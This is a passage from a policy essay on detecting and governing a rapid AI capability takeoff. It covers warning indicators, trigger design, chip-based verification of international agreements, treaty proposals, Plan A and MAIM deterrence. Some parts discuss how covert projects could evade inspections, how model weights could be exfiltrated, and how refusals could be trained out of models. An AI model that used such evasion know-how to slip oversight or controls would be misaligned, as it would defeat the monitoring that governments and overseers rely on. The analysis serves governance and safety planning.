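| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 24 months | 102-fold | 11-fold |

The White House signed an accord with AI companies in September 2026 and has allowed about four months from then to set minimum standards for their internal controls. Voluntary commitments can evidently be put in place much faster than laws, but companies can also abandon them more easily.

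The last column shows the older trend, which some policy advice still uses. For example, IFP tells US policymakers that software engineering capabilities double roughly every seven months. Officials who planned an 18-month process on that basis would expect models to improve about sixfold, but the models could end up five times better than expected.

A longer time horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous, and the trend could slow. But the calculation shows that a law written around today's best model would probably apply to very different models.

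Responding may also take longer than passing the law. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, AI could help defenders about as quickly as attackers. So a month may be enough to order a company to fix its software, but not to protect a population from a new disease.

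### Early signs and informative signs

The buildout gives the earliest warning, but it is poor evidence of a takeoff, because companies also build data centers when they simply expect more customers. Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change someone's mind:

probability of takeoff after the sign = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

- p is the probability of takeoff before the sign.
- a is the probability of seeing the sign if a takeoff is coming.
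- b is the probability of seeing it if no takeoff is coming.

Suppose p, the initial estimate of the probability of a takeoff, is 20%. If a spending boom is 95% likely when a takeoff is coming and 80% likely when it isn't, seeing the boom raises the estimate only to about 23%. Suppose instead that a lab's internal records show progress speeding up with each generation of models, while compute and staff grow as before. If this is 70% likely with a takeoff and 10% likely without one, seeing the records raises the estimate from 20% to about 64%.

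These probabilities are made up, but the result depends mainly on the ratio of a to b, which is about 1.2 for the boom and 7 for the internal records. Even three independent signs as weak as the boom would raise the estimate only from 20% to about 30%. Chip orders, leases and permits aren't independent, because they often come from the same investment plan, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

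The absence of a boom would be more informative, lowering the estimate from 20% to about 6% on the same numbers. Spending data are therefore better for ruling out a takeoff that needs a lot of new hardware than for showing that one has begun. They can't rule out a software loop, which might not need a boom.

Good indicators also produce false alarms if officials check them often. Suppose a government reads the internal indicator every quarter, and no takeoff is coming. If each reading is independent and has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in three years is 72%. Waiting for two positive readings in a row would cut that to about 10%. But confirmation would take another three months, during which the time horizon would almost double, and any two readings would have only a 49% chance of both catching a real takeoff.

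### The autumn of 2026

In late 2026, the visible and internal warning signs moved in opposite directions. Voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures about data centers on November 3, and in all but one they backed restrictions or bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where four communities banned data centers that use more than 25 MW and several others banned data centers altogether.

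Two days later, AI shares fell sharply. The Philadelphia index of chip companies dropped by as much as 11.2% during the day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction, and they worried about higher interest rates and whether the spending would pay off.

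Company spending was still rising. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Their combined plans for the year slipped from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

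These figures came out before the vote, so they can't show how the companies reacted to it. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, cut his forecast afterwards. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he now expected spending growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

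Capability progress showed no sign of slowing either. METR had just concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and later in November it published the 3.6-month doubling time.

Anyone who used share prices to measure AI progress would have become less worried just as better evidence gave them more reason to worry. A slump should have changed their minds very little, because share prices reflect expected profits, and a company can lose money while its research accelerates. Even if a slump were 30% likely during a takeoff and 40% likely otherwise, it would lower a 20% estimate of the chance of a takeoff only to about 16%.

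The votes could still matter for the hardware route. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses might put about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters. But that estimate covers only new capacity, and a software loop would run on existing machines. A company that can't build as much as it planned also has more reason to look for better software.

A slowdown at home could also make construction harder to monitor. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the vote that every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States. Satellites could photograph the new sites, but American officials would have less power to inspect them or demand their records.

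Voters reacted to the visible parts of AI development, with concerns such as water, electricity, land and noise. None of these depends on whether AI research is speeding up. IFP had warned that a backlash against AI could lead to blunt measures such as broad bans on data centers. Such bans would slow AI research, but they would also deprive hospitals, businesses and safety researchers of computing capacity. They might do little to slow research that a lab can do with chips it already has.

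### Nordhaus's economic tests

Economists have looked for signs of a takeoff in national statistics. William Nordhaus (2015) asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* whether progress in computing and AI would cross a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He defined this singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, an extraordinary rate close to the 19% in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

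In the underlying model, machines can replace workers easily enough that growth no longer depends on the supply of labor. As computers improve, companies use more of them, and the owners of machines and software receive a growing share of income. Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning and concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since updated three of the tests.

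| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labor? | Unclear | Dropped, because it is hard to measure |
| Is productivity growing faster? | No | No break from recent levels |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
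| Is information technology a rising share of capital? | Yes | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Do official statistics miss a growing part of productivity? | No | Dropped for now, because regular data are hard to find |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and found that they would take about a century or longer to reach the singularity. Projections that long are very uncertain, and a software loop wouldn't have to follow a past trend in national income.

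Such a test is hard to design. The ratio of capital to output, for example, might rise at first if companies buy huge numbers of computers before AI can do much of the economy's work. It might then fall once machines drive growth, if each one produces more and more.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adds other measures, including interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12. Two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab concludes that no evidence is decisive so far.

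The lab simulates how each measure would vary if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A value in the top 20% of the simulations counts as at least mild evidence, and one in the top 5% counts as strong evidence. If nothing unusual were happening, about 2.4 of the 12 measures should show at least mild evidence, and about 0.6 should show strong evidence. Six measures actually show at least mild evidence, and two of those show strong evidence.

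That is more than chance would predict, but it probably isn't evidence of a takeoff. The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in companies' assets, continue upward trends that began long before the current AI boom. Several of the measures also overlap, so one cause could move many of them together. Output and productivity growth, which should rise most clearly in an economic transformation, were normal.

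These tests would give very late warning, because the Stanford lab deliberately measures economic effects and leaves out more speculative leading indicators. If a software loop produced a dangerous capability before it affected the economy, productivity statistics would change only after the capability existed. They would then give no advance warning, even if officials could confirm the change and respond instantly. The tests are more useful for checking claims that AI has already transformed the economy.

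### The missing real-time indicators

A review that RAND, a US research organization, published in April 2026 found that the world lacks real-time indicators that could give early warning of rapid gains in AI capabilities. The review, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

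Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, and forecasts of a specific year as weak ones. By "robust" they mean consistent and independent, not predictive of when AGI will arrive. They also note that compute is necessary for advanced AI but doesn't guarantee it. This fits the Bayes example, where the spending boom was easy to see but barely changed the estimate.

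The review considers the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. Labs can measure it best, and outsiders would get far less reliable results by inferring it from indirect signs. If powerful AI could arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments would be too slow, so the review recommends tracking several indicators continuously.

Some of this information has become public since April, but mostly in one-off reports, some published months after the changes they describe. To notice an acceleration within weeks, a government would need the same figures from every leading lab at regular intervals.

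Expert forecasts cannot replace these data. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment between 2021 and 2023 in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records predicted scores on AI tests. Both groups underestimated progress, and the forecasters underestimated it more. Officials who wait until most experts agree that AI progress is speeding up may therefore act too late.

### Act now, prepare or wait?

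Governments could restrict automated AI research now, create the power to restrict it now but use that power only if a stated trigger occurs, or wait for clearer evidence before doing either.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare now, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, and legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. Governments should then activate these preparations as evidence of benefits and risks comes in. The proposals include emergency plans, simulated crises, and arrangements with data center operators to pause particular research workloads. Governments could also limit how much a company's AI may improve within a given period, and use AI to speed up their own work.

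For the software loop, the usable warning figures support this argument. A government that starts writing a law when it learns of full automation finishes four months late, while one that already has the powers finishes 13 months early. A new fab gives enough warning for either approach, since even the slower one would leave more than three years to spare.

There are also good arguments against acting early. Sarma and colleagues warn that money and attention spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. New rules could cost small companies more than large ones, discourage open-source development and limit the use of AI for defense. Nobody can count the inventions that people give up because of a rule, so officials may overlook this loss. Chan and colleagues add that delays would postpone benefits such as medical cures.

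The evidence was also less clear in the summer of 2026 than it is now. According to IFP, as of August, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup. A government that imposed strict limits that month would have relied largely on one company's figures. If it had waited until November, it would have had METR's study, but the time horizon would have nearly doubled in the meantime. Full automation might also only maintain the current pace of progress if new ideas become harder to find.

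One rule helps to compare these arguments. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of takeoff divided by the probability of no takeoff is greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the harm that timely action would prevent. Suppose a false alarm would cost $10 billion. If the probability of takeoff is 23%, acting would have to prevent at least about $34 billion of harm in a real takeoff. At 64%, about $6 billion would be enough.

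Weak evidence can justify cheap measures, such as better reporting and emergency plans, while expensive ones need stronger evidence. But this rule doesn't help if someone assumes that the possible harm is practically unlimited, because any measure then seems worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that arguments from catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Supporters of a measure should also have to show that it would prevent some of the harm.

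IFP suggests choosing early measures that have few downsides or bring other benefits if the danger never appears. These measures should target serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and avoid creating an agency that a government is likely to misuse. A general limit on AI research doesn't meet these conditions, but better cybersecurity does, because hospitals and power companies need it anyway.

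Waiting makes more sense for economic policy than for security. Sarma and colleagues think governments can base help for displaced workers on actual job losses and wages, but that security measures should respond to what AI can do, before companies start selling it. Governments still need to have benefit and retraining programs running before they have to expand them.

Preparing powers and using them only after a trigger seems the best choice for the software loop. A serious weakness is that a power to stop research exists from the day the law passes, and a government could use it against a company it dislikes. If the shortest forecasts are right, governments that start preparing today may still not be ready in time.

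### What makes a trigger workable?

A trigger has to come early enough for the response that follows it. If capabilities grow at a steady rate, governments can work backwards from the level they consider dangerous:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((time to confirm + time to respond) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose officials decide that a time horizon of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, would be dangerous. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best public models would reach it in about 19 months, around mid-2028. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate that AI could complete months-long research projects by then.

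If confirmation takes three months and the response takes one month, the trigger should be about 460 hours, which models would reach in early 2028. If the response takes 18 months, the trigger should be about 18 hours. Public models have already passed that level, so a government without prepared powers would already be late.

The doubling time could also shrink, as it would in a software loop. If it fell to two months, even the prepared government would need to set its trigger at 250 hours. Officials should therefore leave a margin and update the trigger regularly. They also shouldn't rely on a single estimate of the time horizon. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show whether the model had passed 18 hours.

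Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their plans once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both could happen soon. At the current rate, public models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed autonomously rose from 1% to 26% in five months. It would pass 50% around January 2027 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month.

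But these two measures of automation may not count the same things. A company could also stay below 50% by changing how it divides work into tasks, or by requiring people to approve steps that they hardly check. A workable trigger needs a standard definition of automation and an auditor who can see the underlying records. Requiring evidence of both automation and faster progress would make false alarms less likely. Officials should investigate any company that stops reporting, since it could otherwise avoid the trigger by withholding data.

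The response should also be specific. IFP proposes that governments first identify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research, or to making existing AI more widely available. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen might accept the rule too, because they would expect it never to apply.

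Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response, because nobody can foresee the circumstances well enough and experts may disagree about what a result means. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

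That history is also a reason not to leave the response entirely open, because officials who don't have to decide may keep waiting. A trigger could instead require a named official to decide within 30 days whether to use the prepared powers, and to explain the decision to the legislature. More frequent reports and extra auditors could start immediately, since they would do little harm if the alarm is false. Limits on research could expire after a few months unless the legislature renewed them. Waiting for the official's decision could delay the response by up to 30 days, or a little more than a quarter of a doubling at the current rate.

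## Can an international agreement be verified if progress comes from software?

A government that restricts AI research at home will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Its auditors have no authority abroad, so it needs either good spies or an agreement that lets each side check the other. Most proposals for such an agreement limit and count AI chips. Counting works when progress comes from adding hardware, but a software loop could make existing chips much more dangerous without changing the count.

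### Why proposals count chips

AI chips are easier to monitor than algorithms, which fit on a memory stick and whose main ideas a good researcher can remember. The chips are physical objects that cost about $30,000 each in 2025, and only a few companies can supply key parts of their production. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that only ASML makes the machines that print them, and that two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips use. AI chips are also easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have so much of this memory.

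Inspectors could look for data centers instead, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect chip tracking to be more reliable. A secret data center may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

Proposals differ widely on how much compute to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that only four set a limit. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, and the most permissive would allow a thousand times as much. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, one of the permissive ones, would also cap processing speed at 10^20 calculations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

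### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control. This gives inspectors three tasks.

| Task | Main method | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep known chips compliant | Move them into monitored data centers and check what they run | Cut the power |
| Track new chips | Follow each one from the factory to a monitored data center | Halt production |
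| Find hidden chips | Combine satellite images, electricity and sales records, and informants | No obvious fallback |

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already manage the first two tasks, at least technically. Monitoring a known chip is no harder when the limit is low, though there are more sites to monitor. Only a handful of factories make the chips and their memory, so governments could watch them all. A secret fab for advanced AI chips isn't feasible today, and would be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

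If the tracking works, inspectors have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. But that search is the task most likely to fail, because sites below about 10,000 H100e look much like ordinary buildings, and it has received less attention than the monitoring of known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't address how the US and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which matters a great deal between rivals.

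### What can inspectors establish about known chips?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer has described its work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent checks, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own.

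| Check | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What a chip has been running | A government may tamper with the chips or their supply |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the data traffic matches the declared work | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity matches the declared total | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
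| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites or false declarations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | The same, through inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | The same, possibly without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Governments could use the last three with little preparation. The technical checks could provide more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until engineers solve many remaining problems. Scher and Thiergart also find that most technical methods need years of development. In the meantime, physical access could often replace them. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that none leave.

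A chip could report its location. Servers around the world would send it messages and time its replies, and a quick reply would show that the chip was near the server that received it. But the chip has to identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else.

Inspectors who know where the chips are also need to know what they are doing, and Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and inspectors check whether it is accurate. They might rerun part of a declared job on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. They then add up the chip-hours they have verified, and the data center passes if the unverified hours are too few for a violation.

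Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors verify 95% of them. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 calculations per hour, so the remaining 360,000 hours would allow about 6.5 × 10^23 calculations, roughly two-thirds of the strictest proposed limit of 10^24. But a site with the equivalent of a million H100s, about the average for the world's five largest sites, could perform 65 times the limit in the unverified 5%. Inspectors there would have to verify more than 99.9% of the hours to keep the unverified calculations below the limit.

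Inspectors could also limit training without access to code. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users, so inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still produce text for customers, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

This would do little against a software loop, because AI systems that do research are already trained. A company only has to run them, which looks like serving customers from the outside. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is training a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. In August 2025, they thought existing systems weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That is out of date now that AI does a substantial share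 of Anthropic's research with little supervision, so an agreement signed today would have to cover how developers use their models as well as how they train them.

Even perfect accounting would show only what the chips had computed. A company might honestly declare a thousand small experiments, all within the agreement's limits, and learn from them how to train its next model with a third of the compute.

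### A limit that falls threefold a year

According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100e today, and an agreement sets its limit exactly there. To keep covering the same capability, the limit has to fall as well:

limit after t years = 100,000 H100e ÷ 3^t

| Years after signing | Limit | Power, at 1 kilowatt per H100e | Could satellites find a site this size? |
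|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Probably |
| 1 | 33,000 H100e | 33 MW | Probably |
| 2 | 11,000 H100e | 11 MW | Probably, but only just |
| 3 | 3,700 H100e | 3.7 MW | Unclear |
| 4 | 1,200 H100e | 1.2 MW | Probably not |
| 5 | 410 H100e | 0.4 MW | Probably not |

The limit falls by a factor of three each year, so it takes about 25 months to fall tenfold to 10,000 H100e. After that, a country could hide a dangerous project in a building that satellites can't reliably identify. If satellites can identify sites down to 3.2 MW, which the test with known sites left open, the agreement would have about three years before that happens. Both estimates assume that nobody is trying to conceal the site.

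A software loop would leave diplomats less time to renegotiate a limit. On the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, software would improve tenfold in the first 11 months after full automation. Once progress was ten times faster than the threefold yearly rate, another tenfold improvement would take only 11 weeks, which is hardly enough time to renegotiate.

Better chips would also shorten it. If a 10 MW site could hold about 51,000 H100e, as Epoch AI's projections for 2028 imply, the limit would fall below that number after seven months. This is a good reason to track new chips strictly, so that hidden sites are left with older, less efficient ones.

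The example may be too pessimistic in other ways. Some new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so a small hidden site would gain less than threefold a year. Its chips would also wear out, and it couldn't easily replace them. But even a fixed number of hidden chips becomes more useful as software improves. If the first search missed 300,000 H100e and software improved threefold each year, after three years those chips could do as much as 8.1 million can with today's software.

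Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### Banning the research

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop the limit from falling. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Under the draft, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data center.

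These are low limits. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the ban would have covered it. A group of 16 H100s running at half speed would need about four years to reach 10^24, but only two weeks to reach 10^22. A run of 10^22 calculations seems safe enough with today's algorithms. But if algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, in about four years an unmonitored run of that size would match a 10^24 run today.

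The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored data centers, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. An international body would classify this research as controlled (allowed under supervision) or prohibited. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

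Scher and colleagues don't like restricting research, but they think leaving it unrestricted would be worse. Unlike average progress, a single breakthrough may make an agreement unstable without any warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Such restrictions have some precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center paid the country's weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty might need similar offers. But much of what they know is already public, unlike bomb design in 1946.

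To check compliance, the US and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that might be tempted to continue it. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Inspectors would also review permitted training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations, which could use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

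Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would take about 100 interviews a week, which is manageable. But the top AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees, and millions of people know the basics.

The checks would probably work best against a large project that continued after the ban, since many people would know about it and some would talk. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. They could work on a new kind of AI for years without starting a training run that any inspector would see.

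Automating AI research makes this worse, because smaller teams leave inspectors fewer people to interview. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A country running a secret project could also try to train the refusals out of its own models.

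The draft also has a procedural weakness. A country that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, but the agreement's Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The US and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. But a refusal would be suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that governments can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation.

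### Plan A: more chips, fewer new algorithms

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the US and China agree to keep adding compute openly while slowing the development of new algorithms, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan slows algorithms rather than compute because a covert project can copy a published or stolen algorithm but can't copy a million chips.

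Under the plan, both countries would move their chips into licensed data centers, where the other side's auditors could see how developers used the chips. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

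The AI Futures Project assumes that China would cheat if it could. Its median estimate is that a covert Chinese project could obtain 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for the risk of detection. The scenario uses about 500,000, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the worldwide total would be used for AI research, so the covert project would have about 1/200th as much research compute as everyone else.

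Better software could eventually make up for a covert project's shortage of chips. If software efficiency triples each year, 500,000 H100e would take about five years to match what 100 million could do at the start. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By the same crude arithmetic, the project's software would have to improve less than about 1.7-fold a year for that to hold. So the plan works only if it considerably slows algorithmic progress, including the progress that reaches cheaters.

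Unlike the treaty draft, Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden, and relies on the open projects being far ahead. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, whatever their share of the total, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

Plan A also proposes "total research transparency", in which almost all algorithms, code and experiments would become public immediately and anyone could buy time on the research computers. Only the model weights and some of the data would stay secret. A company would gain little by racing to find a better algorithm if its competitors could read about it the same day. Independent researchers could also search the records for violations that a small team of auditors missed.

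But covert projects could read the records too. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them under total transparency, 47% if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with the outside world. The group still prefers transparency because it worries more about governments regulating AI badly than about covert projects.

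The plan is meant to protect model weights by limiting each research site to sending out about one megabyte per second. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take only 12 days. Theft would take decades only for models hundreds of times larger. For smaller ones, security would depend on someone noticing the weights in the outgoing data, which the plan would also make public.

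### Objections to Plan A

Some critics think the plan allows too much research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who can talk freely will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers publish and teach, and to have Chinese officials present in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan does slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

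Another commenter objected to the mutual presence because, if officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could then use it secretly at home. This seems to be the most serious difficulty, because it applies to any inspection of software. Inspectors who understand an algorithm can take that knowledge home, which isn't a risk when they only count chips.

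Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects to the growth of compute in the scenario, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and might take less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The plan relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centers if it detects a violation, but at that speed, inspectors who needed several days to be sure would be too late.

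Forethought leans towards the reverse at first, halting hardware growth while letting software advance slowly. Governments could add compute later if this went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centers. One contributor to Plan A also favors a cap on compute, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. But new software would leak to covert projects. Forethought suggests favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, or that run badly on chips outside the official data centers, though neither idea seems ready to rely on.

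*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. A takeoff would give no clear signal like that. The evidence might be an unusual set of research results that experts interpreted differently, and leaders would have to decide whether to wreck both economies because of it. The essay also criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before leaders face that decision. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation, and invited people to propose something better.

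The same essay warns that governments would be able to read most of what people do with AI, at a time when AI runs much of the economy. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. That may be true for customers' conversations, but a software loop can also consist of conversations in which one AI gives research tasks to others.

### When does inspection reveal enough without revealing too much?

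The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman studied this problem with older weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that countries keep paying for arms races, when they could save money by agreeing to limits, because inspection has to show enough to prove compliance without making the inspected country easier to attack. Often no level of inspection does both. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s partly because it feared that the US would use their findings to target its leaders.

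Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that a technology is harder to control when its military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors need to see more. It is also harder to control when it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors who see more also learn other secrets. Agreements are least likely when both are true.

Nuclear technology is fairly well suited to verification. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Few businesses handle uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors at the gates of certain factories to weigh and sometimes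 X-ray departing vehicles large enough to hold a missile. They could learn whether missiles were leaving without seeing how the factory worked.

A ban on biological weapons is much harder to verify. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and drug companies everywhere use it. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989. In 2001 the US rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose the secrets of companies and of its biological defense work.

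AI chips are more like nuclear material, since inspectors can recognize them and few factories make them. But AI research is more like biology, because the same experiment can improve a customer service program or a model that designs its successor, and AI is spreading through the whole economy. So the more progress depends on software, the less useful the nuclear precedents become. Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold, since they count eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, while better software can cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability threefold every year.

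Technology could let inspections expose fewer secrets. For example, a trusted computer could rerun a job and report only whether the result matched. This could work for simple rules, such as a limit on calculations, but to enforce a rule against dangerous algorithms, somebody has to understand an algorithm well enough to judge whether it is a forbidden advance. Under Plan A, nearly everything is published, which avoids this problem because inspectors have few secrets to expose, but it also helps anyone who is cheating. The treaty draft avoids the problem by banning the research, but enforcing the ban requires finding out whether anyone is still doing it.

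Counting chips exposes the fewest secrets, so rivals could probably agree to it first. A limit of 100,000 H100e might then remain checkable for about two years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a tamper-proof processor in slightly less time. Inspectors could attach it to existing chips and compare the chips' activity with what their owner had declared.

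## Could rival states deter a project whose progress they cannot see?

If two governments can't agree on inspections, each can still threaten to wreck the other's AI project. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

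"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might be able to disarm every other state. Its rivals wouldn't trust a promise not to do so, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have less reason to pursue superintelligence. The sabotage would follow an "escalation ladder" from covert interference to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and eventually wider hostilities.

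### What a state would have to see

To carry out a threat of sabotage, a state has to know that its rival has begun the dangerous kind of research, which machines the research runs on, and roughly how much time is left. Afterward, it has to find out whether the sabotage worked.

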